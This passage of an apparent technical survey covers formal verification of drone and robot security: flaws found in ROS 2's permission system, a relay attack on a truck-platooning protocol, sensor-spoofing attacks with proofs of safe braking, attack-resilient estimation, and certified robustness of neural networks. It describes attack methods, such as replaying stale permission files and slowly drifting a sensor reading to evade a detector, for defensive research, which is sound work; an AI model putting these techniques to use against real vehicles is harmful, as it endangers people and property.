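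In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues checked this design against an attacker who controls one legitimate robot in a group (*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*). ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they used a graph of the code to find the 23 functions that matter most for communication. They modelled these in the language CSP# and checked six requirements with the model checker PAT. One requirement was that the permissions in force always match those the owner has set.

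They found four flaws:

- A robot can keep an old permission file and load it instead of the new one. The signature is still valid, so SROS2 accepts it.
- Permissions take effect only when a node starts, so a malicious robot can keep its old access by refusing to restart.
- A default setting signs some messages without encrypting them, which reveals who communicates with whom.
- Permission files in official example projects also list other nodes' permissions, which a malicious robot can read.

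Reusing an old permission file is another form of replay, because the file's signature proves that the owner once issued it but not that it still applies. In tests, one malicious robot could shut down the whole system. ROS 2's maintainers added instructions for revoking old files by hand, but there was no full automatic solution when the paper appeared. Deng and colleagues also built a defence that encrypts each message for a chosen set of recipients and hides who they are.

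This search for flaws did not prove that no others exist. It used a model with two nodes and two channels, and a method designed to report only real flaws, even if that meant missing some.

### Platoons and other vehicle protocols

In a platoon, several trucks drive close together under the leader's control. Boeira and Asplund (2021), in *Exploiting Partial Order of Keys to Verify Security*, analysed Ensemble, a European platooning protocol. They had to piece the protocol together from eight documents totalling 617 pages, and modelled it in about 900 lines of Tamarin.

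Tamarin could not prove any of the 18 secrecy and authentication properties unaided, even with two hours and eight processor cores for each. The proofs were difficult because so many keys protect other keys. If one key is sent encrypted under another, its secrecy depends on the other key's secrecy. Boeira and Asplund extracted these dependencies automatically and used them to specify which facts about keys Tamarin should prove first, which allowed it to prove all 18 properties.

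They also found that security depends on a check that the documents never explicitly require. When a truck joins, the reply names its intended receiver. If the joining truck doesn't check this name, an attacker with a valid certificate can relay the platoon's invitation to a second truck, take the temporary public key from that truck's request, and send the key to the platoon under the attacker's own name. The platoon replies to the attacker, who forwards the reply to the second truck. That truck correctly registers that it has joined the platoon, but the platoon registers the attacker as the new member. The keys stay secret, so verifying secrecy alone would not reveal the attack.

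The result doesn't show whether an attacker can replay messages. One of the underlying standards describes replay detection, but Ensemble doesn't explicitly require it. Boeira and Asplund assumed that vehicles use it. They didn't analyse injective agreement, because each vehicle in the model takes part in only one session.

This omission seems fairly common. Tudorache and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2022 to April 2025 that used ProVerif or Tamarin. They list 25 under general authentication and only five under injective agreement, though some of the 25 may have checked injective agreement without using the term. *P3CDA* (2026) reports three ProVerif queries for a drone authentication scheme. Two are about the secrecy of keys, one is about anonymity, and none tests for replay. By contrast, *Streamlining Plug-and-Charge Authorization for Electric Vehicles with OAuth2 and OIDC* (2025)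 describes a Tamarin proof of injective agreement for installing a car's charging credentials.

### Authority to command

Even injective agreement proves only who sent a command, not whether the sender had the authority to send it. This matters for military drones because several ground stations may share one drone. The Little Bird's authority levels, which come from the NATO protocol STANAG 4586, address this problem.

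The HACMS team used AGREE to check how the aircraft grants and enforces these levels. According to Cofer and colleagues, the aircraft may grant a level only if its current state and the permissions set before the mission allow it.

Checking that the aircraft follows its authority rules complements a protocol proof. Suppose station A hands control to station B, and an attacker then replays A's earlier request for control. If A is still on the list of permitted stations, the aircraft could follow every authority rule and still return control to A. Ruling this out requires a proof that the aircraft accepts each request only once.

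### What a proved protocol leaves open

The code may not follow the protocol. *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) points out that there is normally no formal link between the model and the running program. Tenable's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) describes an example in ROS 2's messaging layer. Although the protocol was sound, some suppliers' software misused a standard function for verifying signed permission documents, so an attacker could create a malicious node and take full control of the system.

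*Sound Verification of Security Protocols* presents a method for carrying properties such as secrecy and authentication from a Tamarin model to the code that implements it, and *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) aims to make this practical for large programs. *AutoTam* (2026) instead generates the Tamarin model from a detailed description of the implementation, including how it reads and writes messages. Tamarin verified the generated model of a simple key exchange in under five seconds, but WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private networks, remained difficult.

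Keys can also leak. A model can include a rule that gives the attacker a chosen key, which shows how far the damage from a leak would spread. If a whole fleet shares one key, an attacker who extracts it from a crashed drone can command every other drone. If each drone has its own key, the attacker can only impersonate that drone or its ground station. A command monitor such as DATUM can then limit what the attacker can do with the stolen key. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) describes how to generate verified monitors for MAVLink.

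Weak configuration can leave a system insecure even when its protocol and code have been proven correct. A proof about signed MAVLink doesn't apply to a drone that flies with signing turned off. *Automating ROS2 Security Policies Extraction through Static Analysis*, by Zanatta, Caiazza and colleagues, reports that developers write ROS 2 permission policies by hand and proposes deriving them from the program's code instead.

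Traffic analysis is difficult to cover in symbolic models because the terms that represent messages have no length or arrival time. Deng and colleagues found manually, not through their model, that ROS 2 sends each subscriber a separate copy of a message. The copies are similar in length and are sent at almost the same time, so an eavesdropper can guess who subscribes to what despite the encryption. Sending packets of equal size at regular intervals would hide this pattern but use more bandwidth and battery power.

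A protocol proof doesn't rule out jamming, because the attacker in the Dolev-Yao model can block every message. A jammed drone has to fly home using satellite signals that the same attacker may be falsifying.

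## Proving safe control when sensors are attacked

An attacker who can't forge a command to the delivery drone may still fool its sensors. The software then follows its specification but uses the wrong position or distance. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) lists demonstrations in which researchers changed the distances measured by a car's lidar (a laser rangefinder) by shining a laser into it, used false satellite signals to make a yacht's autopilot steer off course, and crashed a quadcopter by disturbing its gyroscopes.

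Proofs about vehicle control usually assume that sensor attacks do not happen. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) identify three common assumptions. The first, which a sensor attack violates, is that the vehicle knows where the relevant obstacles are, at least within some error. The other two are that the model includes everything the vehicle and others might decide to do, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough.

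### A braking rule and its proof

Suppose the drone is flying at 20 m/s towards a building and measures the gap with a rangefinder. Every 0.1 seconds, the flight computer chooses between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s². Accelerating is safe only if the drone can still stop before the building. During one cycle of acceleration it travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25.50 metres, so the gap must exceed 27.51 metres.

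A hybrid program can express both the computer's choices and the drone's motion. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic adds a way to state what must be true after every run of the program.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set x to the value e |
| `x := *` | Set x to any value at all |
| `?F` | Continue only if F is true |
| `α; β` | Do α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Do either α or β |
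| `α*` | Repeat α any number of times |
| `x′ = e & F` | Let x change at rate e for any length of time during which F stays true |
| `[α]F` | F is true after every possible run of α |

The drone's program follows a driverless-car model by Platzer that Xiang and colleagues use. The true gap and speed are d and v, and their sensor readings are dₛ and vₛ.

```
ctrl  ≡ dₛ := d; vₛ := v; ((?safe; a := A) ∪ a := −B); t := 0
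plant ≡ d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & (v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε)
safe  ≡ 2B·dₛ > vₛ² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vₛε)
```

The controller may always brake, but may accelerate only if the test called "safe" succeeds. With A = 2, B = 8, ε = 0.1 and a speed of 20, the test becomes 16dₛ > 440.2, or dₛ > 27.51, which matches the calculation by hand. The property to prove is that a drone with enough room to stop at the start never reaches the building:

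2Bd > v² → [(ctrl; plant)*] d > 0

The proof tracks the quantity 2Bd − v². During braking it stays constant, because 2Bd and v² both fall at the rate 2Bv. During a cycle of acceleration it falls by at most (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε), and the test allows acceleration only when it is larger than that. It therefore stays positive, and since v² is never negative, d stays positive too. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can check such a proof for all positive values of A, B and ε at once.

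The result still depends on the physical assumptions. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking from 8 to 7 m/s², the drone needs 31.2 metres instead of 27.5.

### Adding the attacker to the model

To model an attack on the rangefinder, Xiang and colleagues' method replaces `dₛ := d` with `dₛ := *`. The reading can now be anything, so a controller that relies on it alone can guarantee safety only by never accelerating. A weaker attacker can shift the reading by at most five metres:

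```
dₛ := *; ?(d − 5 ≤ dₛ ≤ d + 5)
```

Suppose the sensor reads 30 metres when the true gap is 25. The controller accelerates because 30 is more than 27.51. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 22.99 metres, but the drone needs 25.50 metres to stop. Even if it brakes continuously from then on, it hits the building at about 6.3 m/s. Braking at 25 metres would already have been too late, because stopping from 20 m/s takes exactly that distance. Earlier false readings had let the drone get that close at full speed. If the attack continues while the drone brakes, the controller may accelerate again, and the impact speed can approach √(2 × 8 × 5), or about 8.9 m/s.

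The repair is to subtract five metres from every reading before the test:

2B(dₛ − 5) > vₛ² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vₛε)

At 20 m/s the drone may now accelerate only if the reading exceeds 32.51 metres. The true gap is never less than dₛ − 5, so the original proof still works. However, the drone's flight is slower and more restricted, even when nobody is attacking.

| | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
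| Reading needed to accelerate at 20 m/s | 27.5 m | 32.5 m |
| Top speed for accelerating with a reading of 30 m | 20.9 m/s | 19.0 m/s |
| Reading needed to start moving from rest | about 1 cm | about 5 m |

The low-speed restriction is the most serious one for a drone that delivers to gardens, because the drone could not set off towards anything within five metres. It would need a more trustworthy sensor at close range.

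### Proving that an attack makes no difference

Engineers can sometimes show that an attack has no effect on a system's safety, even if they can't prove that the system is safe without the attack. Xiang and colleagues define two properties of this kind. A system has robust safety if, whenever it is safe without the attack, it is also safe with it. Robustness of high-integrity state, which is similar to noninterference, means that the sensors the attacker controls can't affect certain important variables. For example, a false reading from a car's cabin thermometer should never change the car's speed.

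Both properties depend on a comparison between the attacked system and the original. The systems are equivalent for a chosen set of variables if every run of either system has a matching run of the other in which those variables have the same values at the start and after each control cycle. If the set includes every variable in the starting condition and the safety property, equivalence implies robust safety.

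A failed equivalence proof doesn't show that an attack is dangerous, because the original and attacked systems can both be safe without being equivalent. With the repaired braking rule, the drone is safe whether or not an attacker shifts the reading by five metres. But at a true gap of 30 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, the attacked drone may accelerate while the original must brake, so the two are not equivalent.

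Xiang and colleagues prove equivalence in two ways. One is decomposition, which compares the attacked and unattacked systems part by part. Suppose a vehicle takes a majority vote among three speed sensors, and an attacker controls one. The vote gives the same result with or without the attack, and everything after the vote is identical in both systems, so the systems as a whole are equivalent.

Self-composition handles attacks whose effects spread further. It combines the original program and a renamed copy under attack into one hybrid program, and KeYmaera X then proves that the important variables stay equal in both. The two copies must make the same free choices, such as whether a driver brakes, and must run for the same time in each cycle. Otherwise they would differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. Because the run times must match, the technique doesn't cover an attacker who can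 slow down the control loop.

The paper applies these techniques to three systems. One is a car's anti-lock brakes, which an attacker can mislead by placing a thin electromagnetic device near a wheel-speed sensor. The paper uses decomposition to prove that three sensors and a majority vote give robust safety if only one sensor is compromised. In the model, honest sensors agree exactly, but real sensors differ slightly, so a real vote needs a tolerance, and an attacker can hide errors within that tolerance.

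Another example is based on MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that repeatedly pushed the nose down before two fatal crashes because of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Existing tools could not prove the aircraft safe, so the model leaves its flight dynamics and even its safety property unspecified. Boeing's proposed fix compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, and in the model the software uses an angle of zero if they disagree. Xiang and colleagues report a proof that this makes the system robustly safe when an attacker controls either sensor. But the printed model lets one sensor take any value even without an attack. If the other sensor is then attacked, as the paper defines an attack, both can report the same false angle and pass the comparison. The result is more convincing if it is limited to cases where only one sensor is false.

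The remaining case is a driverless vehicle that sends temperature and acceleration messages over the same internal bus. Self-composition proves that a false temperature can't affect the vehicle's speed, because acceleration messages take priority. The bus in the model carries exactly one message per cycle, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who floods the bus.

### Measuring how much safety an attack removes

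Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, measure how much an attack affects a system's safety instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They define forward safety as the shortest distance between any state the system can reach and an unsafe state. Dividing forward safety under attack by forward safety without an attack gives a robustness ratio. A ratio of 1 means the attack has no effect on forward safety, and a ratio of zero or less means the system can no longer be considered safe.

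The simplest example is a cooling system that must keep the temperature at or below 105 degrees. Normally the temperature peaks at 101 degrees, which leaves a margin of 4 degrees. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.3 degrees raises the peak to 101.3 degrees, so the ratio of the margin under attack to the normal margin is 3.7 ÷ 4 = 0.925.

The original braking rule lets the drone stop arbitrarily close to the building, so it has no safety margin. Under the repaired rule, a drone that starts with enough room always stays more than five metres away when its sensors are not under attack. A three-metre attack reduces this margin to two metres, a ratio of 0.4, and a five-metre attack reduces it to zero. With a five-metre attack, the drone still doesn't touch the building but may come arbitrarily close, so engineers would want to subtract somewhat more than five metres.

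In the paper's braking study, the attacker can shift the speed reading by up to 1 m/s. The controller treats the speed as 2 m/s higher than the reading, and the proof shows that the attack removes at most 75% of the forward margin.

Backward safety instead measures the shortest distance between the permitted starting states and any starting state that could lead to harm, which is how far the starting conditions can move beyond the permitted range before the system becomes unsafe. In the braking study, though, this distance combines metres with metres per second, so the ratio depends partly on the unit of time.

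Calculating the exact margin under attack can be difficult because it requires finding every state the attacked system can reach. The paper therefore uses a simulation distance, which limits how far any state of the attacked system can be from the nearest state the original system could reach. KeYmaera X can verify this limit, which is also an upper limit on the loss of safety. The limit can be loose. In a study of a tank that must contain at least 20 pounds of salt, the attacker can shift the sensor reading by three pounds, and the proved limit on the loss is also three pounds. But the attack doesn't reduce the margin, because the tank's inflow keeps the salt above 25 pounds regardless of the sensor reading.

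### Why redundancy fails

Attack-resilient state estimation assumes that the attacker can send false readings of any size but controls only a limited number of sensors. Suppose the drone has three rangefinders and the true gap is 25 metres. If the readings are 25, 25 and 60, and at most one is false, the gap must be 25. If the attacker controls two sensors, the readings could be 60, 60 and 25, and a majority vote would give 60.

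Readings from sensors that measure different things can also be checked against each other, because the equations of motion relate them. For example, speed can be calculated from successive positions. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system k-sparse observable if its full state can still be determined from measurements over time after any k sensors are removed. When s sensors are under attack and there is no noise, the state can be estimated exactly only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

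The factor of two arises because a false state can fit the readings if a different set of sensors is assumed to be corrupted. Suppose two states each fit the readings when some set of at most s sensors is assumed to be corrupted. Together, the two sets contain at most 2s sensors, and the readings from the remaining sensors fit both states. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they aren't, an attacker may be able to make a false state look as plausible as the true one.

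*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) claims to recover the state even when an attacker controls more than half of the sensors, but its main theorem shows only that the true state is on a list of candidates. In one example where two of three sensors are attacked, the list contains three different states, and the readings do not determine which is correct. Liu's next method requires more redundancy and looks for a state that appears on the list repeatedly. This works against careless attackers, but a coordinated attacker can make the false readings agree. With five rangefinders that each measure the gap directly, three matching false readings outnumber two true ones.

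Finding the answer can be slow even when it is unique. A simple search tries every combination of sensors that might be giving false readings, and with five of 20 sensors under attack there are 15,504 combinations.

The limit on the number of attacked sensors also needs justification. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that the attacker has limited resources and the sensors are physically far apart. This is reasonable for a power grid, but a drone's sensors are centimetres apart. A single false satellite signal could corrupt the readings of every satellite receiver on board, so three receivers might outvote the one camera that is still accurate. Engineers should count the separate ways to attack the sensors rather than the number of sensors.

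### Staying safe without knowing the true state

If one of a drone's rangefinders reads 25 metres and another reads 60, the drone may not need to know which is true, because it can act as if the gap is 25. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) generalises this idea by finding every state consistent with the readings and the assumed number of false sensors, then looking for a command that is safe in all of them.

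A control barrier function defines which commands are safe. Its value is positive inside the safe region and zero at the boundary. A command is safe if it reduces the distance to the boundary by no more than a fixed fraction in one step. If the fraction is a tenth, a drone ten metres from the boundary may move at most one metre closer in the next step.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, added sensor noise and applied the method to a real quadcopter running PX4. The filter changes the planned command as little as possible while keeping it safe for every plausible state. The guarantee assumes that such a command always exists, which the team says is hard to verify in general. For example, if one sensor places the drone beyond the left edge of its permitted area and another places it beyond the right edge, the two readings require opposite moves, and no command can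 satisfy both. In the experiments, the drone switched to a zero-velocity command whenever the filter found no solution.

The quadcopter had to stay inside a square, within three metres of its centre along each axis. The team tried four attacks on one position measurement: fixing its value, adding noise, scaling it and shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square under every attack except noise. It returned once the team switched on the secure filter, and then stayed inside. This is good evidence that the method can run on a real drone, but weaker evidence that it resists real spoofing, because the team injected the false values in software. The two position estimates were also copies from the same flight controller, so the experiment didn't test whether independent sensors would remain uncorrupted. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear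 Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) addresses more general equations of motion.

Reachability analysis is another way to choose safe commands. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the vehicle safe and disturbances push it towards danger. Before the vehicle moves, a computer works out the safe set, the states from which the controller can always keep the vehicle safe. While the vehicle is moving, the system calculates a range of possible positions from each camera image, allowing for limited tampering. It overrides the planned command if that command could take the vehicle out of the safe set from any position in the range.

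In a simulation, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within ten metres of the runway's centreline. An attack on the camera images steered the aircraft off the runway when it was unprotected, but not when it used GUARDIAN. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1-second control cycle.

The aircraft's state had three variables, and the computation needed to prepare the safe set grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for the aircraft, but a trillion for the six variables that describe a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions. The proof also covers only vehicles with a single control input, and one of its conditions must be checked while the vehicle is moving.

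Other recent defences try to identify which sensors are under attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a system that estimates how likely each sensor is to be under attack and switches off those that probably are. When the estimates are uncertain, the system chooses a manoeuvre for which the competing explanations predict different readings. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on driverless vehicles, cites several detectors for false lidar and satellite signals, including one that uses shadows in lidar data to find objects that aren't really there. A detector's success rate against known attacks is useful evidence, but a proof of safe control needs a limit on the sensor errors that go undetected.

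### Is the attack really bounded?

The repaired braking rule depends on the assumption that false readings stay within five metres of the true ones. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues justify such limits by pointing out that an attacker who wants to avoid detection must keep the false readings close to the true ones. This argument works for a long, secret attack, but it is much weaker if the attacker wants to crash the drone and doesn't mind being detected a second later.

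The limit also depends on what the detector compares, because limiting how fast the error can grow does not limit the total error. Suppose the detector checks each new reading against the previous one and the drone's expected motion, and ignores discrepancies of less than 0.5 m/s. An attacker who shifts the reading by another 0.1 metres every second never triggers an alarm, but the error reaches five metres in 50 seconds and 60 metres in ten minutes. Tan, Sundar and colleagues also note that detectors based on a sensor's statistics fail against intelligent attacks, such as replaying old readings.

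A limit on the total error requires an independent reference. The drone could use its accelerometers to track its motion, but their errors accumulate too. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² produces a position error of five metres after ten seconds and 180 metres after a minute. With only the accelerometers as a reference, the drone can enforce a five-metre limit for ten seconds at most, and for less if its starting position is uncertain.

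For the drone, it would be better to prove the five-metre limit too, by showing that any reading the flight computer accepts is within five metres of the true gap. The proof would have to state which sensors are uncompromised, how accurate they are and how long the drone can fly before it needs a fresh reference. It would also need to include a safe response to rejected readings, since an attacker can cause rejections. Returning home by satellite navigation is a poor response if the satellite signals are suspect.

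Limits on image tampering have a similar problem. GUARDIAN's guarantee covers small changes to every pixel, but a printed pattern on the lawn can change some pixels completely.

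## Verifying learned components against manipulated inputs

The delivery drone's perception software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights instead of hand-written rules. Engineers can specify exactly when the signature checker should accept a command, but nobody has a mathematical definition of which images contain a child. Engineers can still try to prove a narrower property, that an attacker can't change the network's answer by changing an image only slightly.

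### Local robustness

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, call a classifier F locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if every input x′ within that distance gets the same answer:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → F(x′) = F(x)

For images, researchers often measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change to any pixel. Cameras typically record 256 levels of brightness, so ε = 2/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to two levels, which is hard to see. If the network outputs a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, the output must fall within a required range instead of matching a label.

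Testing can't establish this property. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or change by up to two levels in either direction, it has five options, and the number of possible images has more than 2,000 digits. Attack programs can search this set efficiently, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful image exists.

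Local robustness also doesn't mean that the original answer was right. If the network misses the child in the original image and is robust there, it misses the child in every nearby image too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness succeeds.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear step. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Suppose a tiny network compares the brightness of two neighbouring pixels:

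y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both pixels have a brightness of 0.5 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The property to prove is that y stays below 0.3.

Interval bound propagation passes these ranges through the network one step at a time. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.2, and the sum lies between 0 and 0.4. The property is true, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The calculation ignores that one difference is the negative of the other, so they can't both be positive.

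Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. When z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). Here that gives ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.1, and adding the lines for the two neurons gives:

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, which proves the property. But the lines are still approximate. When x₁ = x₂, they allow an output of 0.2, although the true output is 0. In a network with many layers, these errors build up and the final bound may again be too loose.

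Branch and bound removes the errors by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument works with the pixels swapped. The maximum is therefore exactly 0.2. If the property required y to stay below 0.15, the search would find the counterexample x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4.

Interval bounds and linear relaxation are incomplete methods because they return "unknown" when the bound is too loose. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are finitely many cases, and the search must end in a proof or a counterexample. The search may take far too long, though, because the number of cases doubles with each extra neuron that could be either on or off. The problem is NP-complete, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis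 in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, verifiers recompute the bounds after each split and drop a case as soon as its bounds show that it contains no counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six classifiers trained to be provably robust. A leading verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness questions and left 5% undecided. The table shows three of the classifiers. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

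| Images | Permitted change per value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so this kind of robustness substantially reduces accuracy on unmodified images. When nobody is attacking it, a drone with a similar trade-off would miss more children than one with an ordinary network.

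### Certificates for larger networks

Networks can also be designed so that it is easy to calculate a bound on how much their output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Kr. If a classifier answers "person" whenever a score f(x) is positive, its answer can't change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on K for the whole network, so ten layers with a constant of 2 give a limit of 1,024, which makes the guaranteed distance too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues keep the constants at 1, partly by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They trained networks with one to two billion weights this way on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs.

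Their guarantee uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and improves on earlier designs by up to 8% at a distance of 1. This distance is small for an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. An attacker can change every value by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level, or change one colour of one pixel from zero to full brightness.

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network answers "person" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the vote can't change within a Euclidean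 distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network answers "person" on 990 of 1,000 copies. With 99.9% confidence the true share is at least 97.6%, which gives a distance of 0.25 × 1.98, or about 0.49.

The remaining 0.1% matters because a camera takes so many pictures. At 30 frames a second, a one-minute descent produces 1,800 certificates, of which about two could be wrong. Certifying every frame would also require running the network 30,000 times a second. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the drone has to act on the vote instead of the network's answer to the original image.

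### From one image to the whole journey

Robustness on a single image is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe flight. One wrong network output may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, while a small error that repeats in every frame can steer a drone into a wall. Closed-loop verification therefore covers the whole cycle of camera, network, controller and vehicle.

The repaired braking rule keeps the drone from hitting the building if every distance reading is within five metres of the truth. Engineers could therefore try to prove that the network's estimate stays within five metres for every image the attacker can cause, then reuse the existing proof about the drone's motion. But the bound would have to hold for every scene the drone might meet, so they would need to describe all the images the camera could produce. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) observes that few closed-loop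 studies handle camera images directly, in large part because of this difficulty.

Researchers usually replace the camera with a generator, a network that turns the vehicle's position into an image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies an emergency braking system this way. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, the generator produces a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image, a perception network uses it to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a learned controller with two layers of 400 and 300 ReLUs controls the brakes. The car has 11.9 seconds, or 238 cycles, to stop without hitting the obstacle.

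The team divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 m/s. They first ran simulations, which produced at least one collision in 3,464 cells. For the rest, they bounded the states the car could reach, splitting cells where the bounds were loose. They also worked backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it, and this settled 3,774 cells, more than any other step. They proved 6,536 cells safe and left none undecided, whereas the best earlier method had left 38% undecided. The computation took 1,043 hours on H100 graphics processors, nearly all of it on the cells the earlier method could not decide.

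Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's braking limit rather than from the network. At its maximum deceleration of 7.93 m/s², the car needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. In about 32% of the starting conditions, no controller could stop it in time.

The proof covers only the images the generator produces, and no theorem connects the generator to the camera. The generator gets the scene's average brightness about right but loses most of the scene's structure. Its images vary with four random inputs that have no physical meaning. The proof allows for the worst combination of these inputs in every cycle, but none of them represents an attacker shining a light at the lens. Akinwande and colleagues also don't rule out rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

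Their own generator, which they used for a colour version of the problem, improves on this. Its only adjustable input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so the proof covers a range of conditions that people can understand. With this generator they decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and they estimate that deciding all of them would take about 3,600 hours. However, they replaced the original perception network with a simpler convolutional one. The original uses attention, an operation that large language models and many recent vision networks rely on and that existing methods bound poorly. In ten hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network but only ten with the attention network, although the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately. Engineers may therefore have to choose between the network that performs best and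 one they can verify.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. This made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has random inputs. Even so, 8% of the starting conditions for balancing a pole on a cart remained undecided. A proof based on one image per state also doesn't cover changes in lighting or attacks.

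### Driving networks and language models

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a cut-down version of YOLO, an object detector widely used in robots, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. But it proved none of the 45 properties of three much smaller traffic-sign classifiers and found counterexamples to 36. The type of network, its training and the permitted change to the image can matter more than the network's size. The two networks in the problem set for vision transformers, which use attention, had at most 76,000 weights, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG16.

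These networks are still far from those in a driverless car, which process high-resolution video from several cameras. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes a test on real dashcam footage, with one network to detect objects and another to choose actions. The test verified robustness in 97% of cases for the smallest of five permitted changes, 83% for the third, 6% for the fourth and none for the fifth. This drop may mean that the networks are fragile, or only that the bounds have become too loose.

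According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), SMT solvers and abstract interpretation for language models so far work only on small networks. An equally serious problem is that no adequate mathematical model yet describes which changes to a text preserve its meaning. A change to an image can be limited to two brightness levels, but text has no equivalent limit, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

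Researchers can verify a small classifier that works on a language model's output. In one of the competition's problem sets, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the researchers generated rephrasings and found the smallest box that contains all of their lists. The classifier was correct throughout the box in 418 cases and wrong somewhere in it in 662. These results are weak evidence about whether an attacker could fool the classifier, because a new rephrasing may fall outside the box and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

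### Stickers, fog and unfamiliar objects

A common objection is that small pixel changes are a poor model of what happens to real cameras. Someone who wants the drone to miss a child is more likely to put a printed sheet on the lawn, which changes a few pixels completely, than to adjust every pixel by two levels. Increasing ε doesn't help, because an ε large enough to include the sheet also includes almost every possible image, with or without a child. Weather causes the same problem. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could take.

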